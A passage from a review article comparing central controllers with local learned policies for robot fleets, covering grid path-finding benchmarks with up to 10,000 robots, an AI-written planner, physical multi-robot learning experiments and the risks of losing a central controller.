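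WPPL, which won the 2023 League of Robot Runners competition, is a central controller. It uses PIBT to draft a plan for the next several steps, then repeatedly erases the paths of a small group of robots, replans them around the others, and keeps the change if the result is better. More attempts give better plans but take longer, so the operator can choose how much computing time to allow.

### Learned policies that decide locally

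Follower, a more recent learned method than PRIMAL, has each robot plan its own route on a map of the floor and use a learned policy to decide how to follow it when other robots are nearby. According to *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024), the robots exchange no messages. They train with Independent PPO and share one set of weights, so execution is decentralised but training is centralised by Amato's definition.

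Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024), in *MAPF-GPT*, used only imitation, without reinforcement learning. They generated 3.75 million path-finding problems with 16 to 32 robots and gave a fast central planner, LaCAM, ten seconds to solve each one. They extracted a billion pairs from the solutions, each matching what one robot could observe with its next move. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the move from the observation.

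Each observation is a list of 256 symbols. The first 121 describe the 11 × 11 cells around the robot and give each free cell's distance from the goal, relative to the robot's own cell. The rest give the positions, goals, last five moves and preferred next moves of up to 13 robots, including the robot itself. No camera can detect another robot's goal or preferred move, so a physical robot would have to receive this information from its neighbours or a server, although Andreychuk and colleagues describe the method as working without communication. It would also need a map of the whole floor to work out the distances.

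*Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that corrects the policy where it performs worst. The method runs the policy on a new problem and, at regular intervals, uses a fast central planner to estimate how long the robots would take to finish from there. If the estimate jumps between two checks, the robots have probably made a mistake. A slower, more accurate planner then provides a better continuation from the earlier point, and the network trains on it. With this method, a network of 2 million parameters performed as well as an earlier one with 85 million.

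The same paper reports runs with up to a million robots. This is possible because each robot considers at most 13 robots, however large the fleet is. But being able to run at this size is little evidence of how well the robots coordinate.

*The Holy Grail of Multi-Robot Planning* (Prorok, Blumenkamp and colleagues, 2021) argues for training a policy on the best solutions to small problems, then using it on large ones. In one example, a policy trained with ten robots on a 20 × 20 grid succeeded more than 80% of the time with 1,000 robots on a 200 × 200 grid, using a thirtieth of the central planner's computing time. The team and the floor area both grew a hundredfold, so the robots were no more crowded than in training.

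### Local policies with a central traffic plan

SILLM combines local decisions with outside guidance. As Choe describes it, each robot runs a network trained to imitate a central planner's refined plans. The network uses information exchanged with nearby robots to rate the robot's possible moves. A procedure like PIBT then settles conflicts between the robots' preferred moves.

The guidance comes in three forms. The simplest gives each robot its shortest distances to the goal. The second adds fixed penalties for travelling in particular directions, like a plan of one-way streets. The third supplies routes that take account of current congestion. A designer can work out the fixed penalties in advance and store them on every robot, so the second form needs no central controller while the robots are running. The third needs up-to-date information about traffic across the floor, which in practice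 requires a central server or a great deal of messaging.

### A central policy built around the map

Choe's own method is a central controller that learns. Its main network has outputs for each cell of the map, not for each robot. Before the fleet starts, the program calculates distances from every cell to every possible goal. These give each robot default probabilities for its moves, which strongly favour short routes and ignore traffic. At every step, the controller then does the following:

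1. **Draw the scene.** It turns the whole floor into a stack of 21 map layers, which include obstacles, robots' positions and last moves, the directions of their goals, and the routes they are likely to take.
2. **Score the cells.** A small convolutional network, which applies the same learned pattern detectors all over the map, gives each cell scores for waiting and for the four moves. It produces separate scores for each of the next four steps.
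3. **Weigh the routes.** For each robot, the controller considers the possible routes over the next four steps. It adds up the scores S along each route, adjusted for the direction of the robot's goal, and changes the route's default probability P to a value proportional to P × exp(S/τ). The temperature τ sets how strongly the scores count.
4. **Share out the cells.** If several robots are likely to want the same cell, the controller makes that cell less attractive to all of them, and repeats this adjustment many times across the floor.
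5. **Move.** Each robot takes its most probable move. If two moves still conflict, the simulator cancels at least one of them, and that robot waits.

Suppose a robot can pass a shelf on the left or on the right, with default probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If congestion gives the left route a total score of −0.45 and the right route scores 0, then at τ = 0.15 the left route's weight is 0.9 × e^−3, or about 0.045. After rescaling, the robot goes left with probability 31% and right with probability 69%.

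The network runs once per step for the entire fleet, and its computation depends on the area of the floor. The rest of the method takes more work as robots are added, but it avoids the exponential growth in joint actions because each robot keeps its own five options. The network has fewer than 40,000 parameters, very few by current standards.

Training uses reinforcement learning, and the reward is the number of goals the whole fleet reaches. Choe trained on small maps with at most 160 robots, then used the same policy for 10,000 without retraining. This zero-shot scaling works because the network produces outputs for places rather than robots.

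Looking four steps ahead also helped the fleet organise its traffic. In a small warehouse with 400 robots, versions that scored only the next move often sent robots into a narrow passage from both ends. About 12% of the robots leaving such passages had come out the way they went in. With four steps, this fell to 7%. In one passage that Choe traced in detail, traffic became almost entirely one-way, although nobody had programmed that rule.

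### Ten thousand robots on one computer

Choe compared these methods on six maps with 10,000 robots each. The table gives results for a warehouse, where robots occupied about a quarter of the free cells, and for a street map of Berlin. Throughput is in goals per step, and step time in milliseconds.

| Method | Who decides | Warehouse throughput | Warehouse step time | Berlin throughput | Berlin step time |
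|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choe's policy | Central controller | 42.3 | 8 | 33.0 | 9 |
| SILLM, fixed directions | Each robot, with local messages | 42.3 | 13 | 21.6 | 13 |
| SILLM, congestion-aware routes | Each robot, with central guidance | 35.4 | 277 | 30.0 | 300 |
| WPPL | Central controller | 42.8 | 1,809 | 19.9 | 1,187 |
| PIBT | Priority rule between adjacent robots | 19.1 | 7 | 14.9 | 7 |
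| Follower | Each robot, without messages | 8.5 | 2,629 | 8.8 | 3,903 |

On the warehouse map, the local policy with fixed directions does as well as the central one. Much of its success comes from the directions, since SILLM with only shortest distances reached 27.3. In a building with regular aisles, a good traffic plan made in advance can apparently replace most of the coordination a central controller would provide while the robots are working.

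On Berlin's irregular streets, however, Choe's central policy reached about 50% more goals than SILLM with fixed directions. Giving SILLM congestion-aware routes closed most of this gap, which suggests that the local policy lacked information about distant traffic. But WPPL, which is also central, did worse than either version of SILLM, so a planner with full information can still do worse than a local policy if it uses that information badly.

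Follower's poor results have several possible causes. Its robots don't send each other messages, and it has no traffic plan. Choe also tested the published version without retraining it, and that version had been trained on mazes with at most 256 robots. SILLM's networks had been trained on smaller versions of the test maps, and Choe's policy on maps of the same general type. On an open map with only 10% obstacles, Follower reached 40.3 goals per step and Choe's policy 54.2, a much smaller gap than in the warehouse.

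The simulated robots wait as long as the program needs, so the step times don't affect the throughput figures. The step times show only whether a method could keep up with a real fleet.

These timings are a poor guide to how quickly the local policies would run on real robots. Choe found that one desktop computer with one graphics card took 2,629 milliseconds to choose moves for all 10,000 robots using Follower and update the simulation. In a real fleet, each robot would do only its own share, or about 0.26 milliseconds of that work. A robot's processor would be slower than the desktop, and a single decision can't benefit from processing many at once, but even a hundredfold slowdown would make that only 26 milliseconds. Sartoretti and colleagues measured well under 200 milliseconds per robot for PRIMAL on an ordinary processor in 2018.

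The times also exclude communication. Radio delays could easily exceed the difference between 8 and 13 milliseconds, whether robots report to a central controller or exchange messages with their neighbours.

With a sixteenth of the improvement attempts, WPPL took 232 milliseconds instead of 1,809 and still reached 42.0 goals per step in the warehouse. If a robot needs about a second to cross a cell, that leaves plenty of time to spare, so computing time no longer rules out central control of 10,000 robots on a grid.

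For the warehouse, Choe's program also spends 17.5 seconds, not counted in the step time, preparing distance tables that take up 5.5 gigabytes of memory. The tables grow with the square of the number of free cells, so a floor ten times as large would need about 550 gigabytes. Memory therefore limits the size of the building more than the size of the fleet.

### Comparisons with smaller fleets

Skrynnik and colleagues built POGEMA to compare learned methods, planners and hybrids of the two on the same problems. Central planners performed best, with LaCAM leading in the one-shot tests and RHCR, a rolling-horizon planner, in the lifelong ones. They led on maps like those used in training, on unfamiliar city maps, and on small puzzles that robots can solve only by cooperating. General-purpose multi-agent reinforcement learning methods did far worse in the one-shot tests, though some were competitive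 with the hybrids in the lifelong ones. The best decentralised methods in the lifelong tests were Follower and a related method that runs a tree search for every robot at every step. Members of the research group that built POGEMA had also developed both of these methods, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased towards central planning.

RHCR lost on one measure, which POGEMA calls scalability. Scalability here measures only how fast computing time grows as robots are added. A method whose computing time doubles when the fleet doubles scores 1, and one whose time quadruples scores 0.5. The score doesn't count goals reached, so a method could get a perfect score while its robots are stuck in a jam.

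Zheng and colleagues kept a central planner and used learning to improve the order in which it plans the robots' paths. The first robot takes its shortest route, and each later one treats the robots already routed as moving obstacles. Planning in sequence avoids the doubling of copies in conflict-based search, but a bad order can leave a low-ranked robot with no route at all. Zheng and colleagues trained a network to read every robot's shortest path and propose five orders. The planner tries all five, keeps the one that best combines short paths with few failures, and makes robots wait where collisions remain.

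They tested it on maps modelled on an Amazon fulfilment centre and on the denser layout of Symbotic, a warehouse automation company that employs two of the researchers. The planners had about one second per planning step. The table shows how many goals each robot reached on average in 800 steps.

| Method | Amazon-style, 80 robots | Amazon-style, 120 robots | Symbotic-style, 80 robots | Symbotic-style, 120 robots |
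|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned orders | 31.8 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| Random orders | 30.9 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| WPPL | 29.7 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Search over priorities | 22.1 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| PIBT | 21.2 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

Searching over priorities, which means trying different choices of which robots yield to which, was the best of these five methods for 80 robots on the Symbotic-style map but the worst for 120. The old objection to central search therefore still applies when aisles are narrow and time is short, even for fairly small fleets. The other central planners did better with 120 robots, and all of them outperformed PIBT's one-step rule.

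Zheng and colleagues report that learned orders raise throughput by an average of 25% over random ones. The gain falls to 6% on the Amazon-style map (3,364 goals versus 3,170) and 8% on the Symbotic-style map (1,740 versus 1,611) when each method uses the fleet size and planning horizon that suit it best. Learning helped most when there were too many robots for the floor, a problem an operator could also solve by removing some.

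### A planner written by AI

In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent write a central planner to complete as many tasks as possible on five problems from the 2024 League of Robot Runners. The agent started from existing code, including PIBT and WPPL. All five problems used the same grid of 32 × 32 cells, 819 of them free. Robots had to turn before moving in a new direction, and the planner had one second per step to assign tasks and choose moves.

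The agent repeatedly changed the program, ran it in simulation and looked for the causes of delays. The first versions completed only 54 tasks with 800 robots. The total rose to about 2,400 when waiting robots turned in advance towards their next move, to about 3,000 when the program compared more plans at each step, and to more than 4,000 when it tested possible moves in short simulations. The search took 42 hours and cost about $700. The final program contains no language model, so it runs quickly.

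Eder and colleagues compared it with the two best entries in the competition's combined category. Their results are shown below, converted to tasks per step.

| Robots | AI-written planner | Better competition entry | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 7% |
| 200 | 2.26 | 2.03 | 11% |
| 400 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 11% |
| 700 | 2.79 | 2.61 | 7% |
| 800 | 2.13 | 1.58 | 35% |

Some of the gain comes from assigning tasks better, and the program was tuned to this map. After it was retuned for a new map, its throughput was within 3.9% of the original results. A much better central planner than today's best may therefore be developed soon, at little expense, and a local policy that outperforms today's best would then have to be compared with the new one. The same technique could also produce better local rules, but Eder and colleagues didn't try this.

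### When the floor fills up

In these tests, the planner's output peaks at 400 robots and is about a third lower at 800, when only 19 cells remain free. Milner and colleagues found the same pattern, called retrograde scaling, in their decentralised swarm. Central control may change the number of robots at which output peaks, but it can't add free cells for them to move through.

Choe's policy fails more abruptly. In a small warehouse of 33 × 57 cells, it reached 9.5 goals per step with 700 robots but only 1.1 with 1,000. A version of PIBT that adds learned traffic costs fell only from 8.0 to 5.6. Choe attributes the collapse to competition for cells, which links robots into groups. The largest group averaged about four robots during training, but more than 3,600 when 20,000 robots shared a 256 × 256 grid. The usual number of adjustments was then too small to settle which robot should get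 which cell. More adjustments recovered part of the loss, but they took up to 300 milliseconds per step.

Policies also sometimes performed poorly at robot densities they had seen in training. On the Berlin map, the policy trained on warehouses reached only 7.2 goals per step, compared with 33.0 for the one trained on irregular maps. On a map of Paris, the policy trained on irregular maps averaged 33.2 goals per step over 2,500 steps but 23.4 over 10,000, because some training runs produced policies that let jams build up. Retraining with smaller adjustments towards the end of training prevented the decline.

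A fleet can also have high throughput while some of its robots never reach a goal. On the Berlin map, about 0.6% of robots, or some 60 in a fleet of 10,000, reached none in 2,500 steps. The reward depends only on the fleet's total throughput, so training doesn't directly reward the policy for helping these robots.

### What grid simulations leave out

In these simulations, every position report is exact and arrives instantly. If instead a robot moving at one metre per second over cells half a metre wide had its report delayed by half a second, the controller would place it one cell behind its true position. An error in the robot's own position sensor can have the same effect. These errors affect both central and decentralised control, but a central controller depends on a radio link even for information that a robot could get immediately from its own sensors.

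Real robots also don't move in sync. They accelerate, brake and turn at different rates, and one may take twice as long as planned to cross a cell. If a plan has robot 3 pass a crossing just before robot 7, a delay to robot 3 can put both in the crossing at once. On the grid, the simulator cancels conflicting moves, and the robots affected lose a step. On a real floor, a separate safety system would have to stop the robots, and heavy machines need time and distance to stop.

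Prorok and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that robots whose local policies rely on messages usually learn to communicate synchronously, with every message arriving on time. Real messages arrive late, out of order or not at all, and a faulty robot may send false ones. At the time, they knew of no study that had measured how these problems affect learned policies.

Eder and colleagues removed some of these simplifications in a second experiment, a detailed simulation of warehouses run by the automation company KNAPP. The robots have three-dimensional shapes, limited acceleration and turning speeds, and start and finish their movements at different times. A wide robot may sweep into the next lane as it turns.

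Coding agents wrote a new central planner for these warehouses. It lets a robot start a movement only if the space it will sweep through is clear of all other robots and of the entire path of any robot already moving. Two moving robots therefore can't collide, however late either one is. The planner also checks that it could still return the whole fleet to a set of safe positions. From there it can shuffle robots like the pieces of a sliding puzzle until each reaches its goal. Eder and colleagues proved, under stated assumptions, that the planner avoids collisions and completes every goal that isn't withdrawn or replaced.

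In a warehouse with 65 robots, it completed 775 orders an hour, 59% more than the 488 completed by KNAPP's own system. It also did better in five smaller warehouses, but KNAPP hadn't tuned its system for those. This test is better evidence about working conditions than any of the grid results, though its fleet was much smaller. It didn't include a learned local policy, so we don't know how a method like SILLM would perform with the same delays and turning robots.

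## Experiments with physical robots

Even the KNAPP warehouses were simulated. On physical robots, grippers slip, clutter makes camera images harder to interpret, and two machines of the same model move slightly differently. Someone also has to reset the scene after every attempt, so researchers often compare policies over ten or twenty trials, far fewer than a simulator can run.

### One model copied to each robot

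CHORUS, a system that Doshi and colleagues built at Stanford University, allows a rare comparison between local decisions and a central policy on physical robots. It adapts π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model whose original training covered single robots, many of them with two arms.

The robots had Kinova, ARX and YAM arms. One person could make the recordings by driving two robots at once, with a phone in each hand. The researchers split each recording into examples that paired one robot's camera images and joint readings with that robot's next movements. The network therefore never received two robots' views together, but it learned from both robots' data from every interaction.

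| Task | Recordings | Trials per policy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a laundry basket | 43 | 10 | Both robots grasp an end and place the basket on a mat |
| Pull out a tape measure | 29 | 12 | One robot takes the tape from the other and extends it |
| Hand over a book | 45 | 18 | One robot grasps the book and the other lets go |
| Carry a basket through a door, with three robots | 34 | 10 | One robot opens the door and backs away, and two carry the basket through without a collision |

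In the first three tasks, a team that got partway earned half a point. Between a third and a half of the trials of those tasks included objects that were not in the recordings.

The researchers chose ways of doing each task that kept the relevant teammate and workspace in view of at least one of each robot's cameras. The results therefore apply to robots that can see each other work, and provide little evidence about teammates in different aisles.

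In the tape and book tasks, each robot moved for about 1.3 seconds before choosing its next sequence of movements, and one robot could start a new sequence before the other had finished its own. In the basket task, the sequences lasted 3 seconds and the paper's appendix describes them as synchronised, so the two robots may have started each sequence together. The policies ran on a desktop graphics card, but each decision used only one robot's information.

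Pretraining made a large difference. On average, CHORUS succeeded 64 percentage points more often than separate policies trained from scratch. The robots without pretraining often got out of step. In the basket task, for example, the Kinova would grab its handle and move off before the ARX had hold of the other.

### Why the central version fell behind

CHORUS matched or beat the central version on all three two-robot tasks, scoring 0.833 to the central version's 0.611 in the book handover. The central version was the same pretrained model, adapted to receive both robots' camera feeds and control both robots' movements. It had strictly more information, so in principle it could have done at least as well as CHORUS.

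Over 18 trials, that is 15 points against the central version's 11. If every trial was a full success or a full failure, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a 26% probability of a gap at least this large between two equally good policies. It takes about 200 trials of each policy to reliably tell one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. The handover result is therefore decent evidence that the central version was not much better, but weak evidence that it was worse.

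Doshi and colleagues suggest that the central version differed too much from the model's pretraining. π0.5 has four camera slots, which during pretraining held the front, back, base and wrist views of a single robot. The central version had to fill them with a top view and a wrist view from each of two robots. Its input was also larger, and whenever the robots fell slightly out of sync, the combined views no longer resembled the recordings.

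A mismatch in speed is a less likely cause. The YAM makes 30 movements a second and the Kinova 15, so a central policy needs a common rate. The researchers tried both speeding up the Kinova's data and slowing down the YAM's, and the central policy scored 0.611 each time.

If their explanation is right, the experiment is evidence about pretrained models as much as about centralisation, and a model pretrained on teams might reverse the result. One network can certainly move two arms, since much of π0.5's pretraining consisted of two-arm control, and RoboBallet's network directed eight arms in simulation. But the central version of CHORUS had to learn a new camera layout from at most 45 recordings per task. Training a central and a local policy from scratch on the same recordings could separate the effect of pretraining from that of centralisation, but Doshi and colleagues trained only a local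 policy this way. For now, their result is a good reason to prefer local control when adapting a single-robot model to a small team.

### One network for two robots, or one each

Doshi and colleagues also compared CHORUS with a version that gave each robot its own network, adapted only to that robot's data. The two did about equally well on the ordinary tasks but differed on a harder handover, in which the YAM followed a script to move the book sideways and the Kinova had to track the book.

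The Kinova recovered in 17 of 20 trials with shared weights and in 9 of 20 with the separate network. When the book moved left, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with shared weights and 3 of 10 with the separate network. When the book moved right, it succeeded in 9 of 10 and 6 of 10. The separate network usually closed the gripper too early, at the place where the book had been in most of the recordings. If the two versions were equally reliable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's test), so this is firmer evidence than the handover comparison with the central version.

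The comparison favours centralised training. In both versions, each robot made its own decisions and sent no messages. The only difference was whether a robot's network had also learned from its teammate's recordings. The researchers think that training on both sides of every interaction taught the shared network to predict what a teammate would do.

The three-robot team succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. While the Kinova opened a door, two YAMs lifted a laundry basket, waited, and carried it through. One YAM had no rear camera and couldn't see whether the doorway was clear, so it had to use the other YAM's movements to judge when to go. This shows that a robot can get some of the information it needs by watching a teammate, without a radio. But with ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and the researchers report no central policy for this task. A central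 policy would also have had less training data, because it needs data from all three robots in the same run. A fault had spoiled some of the door-opening data, leaving 18 usable recordings for the Kinova and 34 for the YAMs.

Doshi and colleagues concede that some tasks need central control, such as opening two grippers at exactly the same control step. At 15 steps a second, the grippers would have to open within about 67 milliseconds of each other. A robot that commits to 1.3 seconds of movement at a time can't do that by watching its teammate. But two robots with synchronised clocks might manage it with a single message giving the time to open, so such tasks may need shared information more than a single decision-maker.

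Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EgoSwarm*, trained one policy for a whole team of robots, using robot data and more than 50 hours of recordings of people working together while wearing cameras and radio tags. Each robot runs a copy of the policy on its own computer, using what it senses and what its neighbours send. It gives less weight to a message that is old, came over a poor link, or rests on an uncertain position estimate.

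EgoSwarm's robots succeeded in 72.2% of trials on average, across household, industrial and wire-handling tasks. The tasks and robots differ from those of CHORUS, so the two success rates don't show whether messages help. Both systems learned centrally. In EgoSwarm, a teacher network first learned from the reconstructed interactions of the whole group, and a student network then learned to imitate it using only the information one robot would have.

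### The base and arm of a single robot

Zhao and colleagues tested local control on one robot, a wheeled base carrying an arm. The robot had to bring the tip of the arm to a given point, which could require driving, turning and reaching. They trained three controllers in simulation. The first used one policy, which received every measurement and moved both the base and the arm. The second used separate policies for the base and the arm, and each received every measurement. The third also used separate policies, but each received only local measurements.

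The researchers then ran the controllers on the physical robot without further training, using three target points. They measured the distance between the arm's tip and the target in normal operation, with the arm disabled, and with the arm disabled in an unusual starting position. When the arm was disabled, the base had to bring the tip to the target by driving.

| Controller | Normal operation | Arm disabled | Arm disabled, disturbed start |
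|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, all measurements | Closest to the target | Fairly stable, but further from the target than the local policies | Failed to settle in some trials |
| Two policies, all measurements | Slightly further away | Moved away from all three targets | Did not succeed |
| Two policies, local measurements | Nearly as close as the best | Closest to the target | Closest to the target |

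Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests in a different simulator from the one used for training, with ten runs per target. They shifted the target at random within a cube half a metre across. The results followed the same pattern, and only the local policies succeeded consistently after the disturbed start.

The second controller split the decisions between base and arm but gave both policies all the information, and it coped worst with the disabled arm. The robustness therefore apparently came from limiting what each policy received, not from splitting the controller in two. Zhao and colleagues suspect that two networks with full inputs needed more training data. This explanation fits a little awkwardly with their proof that single and separate learners receive the same updates when both see everything, although the proof doesn't guarantee that two actual training runs will end alike.

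A likely reason for the result is that a frozen arm produces combinations of measurements that never occurred in training. A policy that receives all of these measurements may respond badly, while a base policy that receives only a few from the arm is less likely to. The central version of CHORUS may have had a related problem, because its input covered the whole team and so could differ from the training data in more ways.

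If so, a central policy trained on such failures might have done as well. The simulator could have frozen the arm at a random angle in, say, one training run in five, so that the central policy could learn to drive the base with the arm stuck. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this. They state that the disturbed starting position never appeared in training, so the test measured how the controllers handled a condition they hadn't been trained on. Handling such conditions better is an advantage of the local policies because designers can't foresee every fault, although a broken arm is one of the first they would think of.

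The researchers tested the physical robot on three targets under each condition. The ten simulated repeats add confidence about these particular policies but are weaker evidence about the three methods. The researchers describe no repeated training runs for this robot, and another run of the same method might have produced a more or less robust policy. The base and arm are also bolted together and share a computer, so the test leaves out the radio delays and traffic of a real team.

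An older experiment split control of a small soccer robot in a similar way, with one learner for forward speed and another for turning. Both learners received the same measurements. The central learner kept a value for each of 15 combined actions, while one separate learner had seven options and the other had three. In simulation, the separate learners needed 441 attempts to match the best scoring rate that the central learner reached in 1,000 attempts. In 70 attempts each on the physical robot, the best separate policies scored about eight more goals than the best central policy.

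That was early evidence that separate learning can be faster on a real task, but the central learner used a joint-action table, which a modern network with separate outputs doesn't need. Under both methods, an overhead camera tracked the robot and a single computer sent its commands by Bluetooth, so only the learning was decentralised.

### Arms that learn through a server

The largest recent experiments with learning on physical robots use a central learner. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 two-armed robots at separate workstations, all practising the same task, such as packing a phone and its accessories into a box. A data centre computes each robot's movements from that robot's own camera images and joint readings, and trains the policy that they all share. The robots don't cooperate on any object, so the experiment tests fleet learning but not coordination between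 robots.

The policy starts from human demonstrations and corrections, then improves from the robots' own attempts in a repeating cycle:

1. A robot attempts the task, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. Successful attempts go into a common store.
3. After a failure, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches the store for the ten successful attempts that contain the most similar moments.
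4. Training then draws more often on those moments, together with a second of movement on either side.
5. The robots receive the updated policy.

For example, if one robot fumbles a charger, the policy trains on what other robots did when they held a charger in the same position and succeeded. The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
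|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting a phone away | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

With 120 trials, the gains on most tasks are well beyond chance. For phone packing, the 95% range is about 71–85% before and 94–99.5% after. The exception is the flower task, where failures fell only from two to one.

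More robots generally helped. On phone packing, eight robots left the policy worse than at the start, 16 raised it to 86.7%, and 96 to 98.3%. But every robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots also produced about six times as much data as 16. The experiment doesn't show whether 16 robots practising six times as long would have done equally well. They might not, because a policy can adapt too closely to the quirks of a few machines. In the earlier stage of training with human corrections, policies that learned on a single robot sometimes did worse than before on other robots.

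Pooling the data wasn't enough by itself. When 16 robots trained on all the stored successes equally, without the search for relevant moments, success on phone packing fell to 64.2%, well below the starting level. Selection also mattered in Benjamin and Abate's simulations, where much of the networked agents' advantage came from choosing among policies by score, but in the robot experiment a central learner does the choosing.

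The researchers also compared their method with one that improves a policy on a single robot, and theirs did better by an average of 12.3 percentage points. This is the closest the study comes to testing independent learning. However, the two methods use different algorithms, and the single-robot method also relied on human corrections, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of pooling alone. The study includes no robots that learn from each other directly.

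A central learner doesn't have to wait for its slowest robot. During a run of about eight hours with 96 robots, each robot sent in its attempt as soon as it finished, and training continued on whatever had arrived. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have collected only a third as much experience if each update had waited for one attempt from every robot. Faults took up 1.3% of the robots' working time, and the other robots kept working when one failed. The run shows that the system can tolerate broken robots, but not what would happen if the data centre or its link failed.

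The fleet needed a fast connection to send its recordings. One phone-packing attempt takes up about 1.58 gigabytes, and the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, or roughly 5 gigabits a second. It had a dedicated 30-gigabit connection. Ten thousand robots sending full recordings at the same rate per robot would need over 500 gigabits a second. Exchanging policies directly would also require large transfers, because a model with 3 billion parameters, like the one in CHORUS, takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

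Two other projects have the same central structure. *SOP* (2026) connects a fleet of robots to one online learner. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trains a single policy with 16 two-armed robots and reports an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks.

### Small robots that exchange controllers

Learners that communicate with their peers have run on physical robots mainly where the policy is small enough to send by radio. *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (2024) uses the term "decentralized learning and execution" for robots that keep adapting in this way after deployment, and notes that the policies of most robot swarms don't change after that point.

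*Three-fold Adaptivity in Groups of Robots* (Heinerman, Drupsteen and Eiben, 2015) presents such a method for the e-puck, a wheeled robot 7 centimetres across. A neural network with at most 18 weights controls the robot, turning readings from eight distance sensors into two motor speeds. A robot scores well by driving fast and straight while avoiding obstacles.

Each robot tests a controller for about ten seconds. In most tests it tries a new one. It makes this by randomly changing the weights of its current controller or, less often, by copying in weights it has received from another robot. The robot keeps the new controller if it scores higher and otherwise goes back to the old one. In the remaining tests it checks its current controller again, in case the earlier score was luck. After every test it broadcasts its controller if the score is above a set threshold.

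Because a robot tests a controller before adopting it, a false score from a faulty neighbour would do limited harm. In Benjamin and Abate's scheme, by contrast, agents adopt policies based on the reported score. Testing takes time, since a robot spends ten seconds driving with every bad controller it receives.

Heinerman and her co-authors ran this version in simulation, with six robots and 50 repetitions. When all the robots used the same sensors, sharing raised the average score by 30% to 60% over learning alone. When each robot had a different set of sensors switched on, the gain was at most 30%, though sharing still sped up learning. This difference matters for physical robots because no two are exactly alike.

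In *Evolution, Individual Learning, and Social Learning in a Swarm of Real Robots*, Heinerman, Rango and Eiben (2015) found that physical Thymio II robots, a small wheeled model, learned faster and ended up with better controllers if they shared controllers with each other. In *On-line Evolution of Foraging Behaviour in a Population of Real Robots*, Heinerman, Zonta and colleagues (2016) showed that six physical robots could develop a working foraging behaviour in one hour, without simulation.

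A later hardware study, *Benefits of Social Learning in Physical Robots* (Heinerman, Bussmann and colleagues, 2019), reached a more cautious conclusion. Thymio II robots learned obstacle avoidance and foraging, and sharing controllers "seems to at least parallelise the search", meaning that the robots divide the trial and error between them and finish sooner. For example, if four robots reach a given score in two hours and eight robots reach it in one, both groups have used eight robot-hours. A server that collected the same controllers could divide the work in the same way, so comparing robots that share with robots that learn alone can't show whether sharing between robots is better than using a central server.

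How much sharing helps also depends on how well each robot learns by itself. In *Importance of Parameter Settings on the Benefits of Robot-to-Robot Learning*, Heinerman, Haasdijk and Eiben (2019) tested 50 combinations of settings for the individual learner in simulation, then added sharing to the ten best and to ten from the middle of the ranking. Sharing sped up learning under almost all of these settings, but their earlier work had found larger benefits for middling settings than for good ones. Benjamin and Abate likewise found that communication helped more when the agents' own estimates were poor. A study that gives its independent learners poor settings will therefore exaggerate the value of sharing.

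There seems to be no replication of the Thymio experiments from 2025 or 2026. The closest independent support comes from an experiment with Kilobots, which are very small, simple robots. In *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (2021), each robot started with a random policy and could exchange policies only with robots that came within range. The swarm gradually learned to gather in a lit area covering 6% of the floor. By the end, about half the swarm was in the light, eight times as many robots as random placement would put there.

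The researchers had modified these robots to move about ten times as fast as ordinary Kilobots. They estimate that learning would otherwise have taken 100 times as long, because the rate at which wandering robots mix grows with the square of their speed. A swarm with short-range radios can therefore spread good policies by moving, but stationary robots would need longer-range radios or a chain of neighbours.

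Physical movement also makes it harder to score a policy fairly. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) notes that a robot may measure its reward before its movements and surroundings have adjusted to a new policy, so the score partly reflects the old one. For example, a good controller may score poorly because the previous one left the robot against a wall. The e-puck method allows 1.5 seconds for recovery before each test. In the simulated study of settings, the program moved any robot stuck against a wall to a random place. With physical robots, a person would probably have to do this.

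## Tests with failed robots and lost messages

A robot team in daily use will eventually lose a robot, a radio link or a server. The simulations of failed learning updates and the trials with one robot's disabled arm do not show how a working team copes with such losses.

### Losing the central controller

A central controller is a single point of failure. Adding a second server can reduce this risk, but how much depends on whether the two servers fail independently. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. Two such servers that fail independently would both be down for about half a minute a year. But if one outage in twenty comes from something that stops both machines, such as a software bug or a power cut, the fleet would be without a controller for about 26 minutes a year.

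Self-driving vehicles can also stop all at once. Spooky (2026) reported in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* that more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan on the night of 31 March 2026, leaving some passengers inside for up to 90 minutes. The article gives no cause, so the cause could have been a server or software that all the cars share. Any decentralised team whose robots share network weights faces the second kind of risk, because an input that one copy handles badly will cause trouble for every copy.

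Another reply is that robots can fall back on local rules when they lose contact. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) simulated a design between central control and full decentralisation. They divided fleets of 20 to 100 warehouse robots into four groups, each with its own coordinator and no controller above them. Each coordinator receives its robots' positions and chooses their moves together. It also exchanges messages with the other three coordinators, and a small network estimates the content of any message that fails to arrive.

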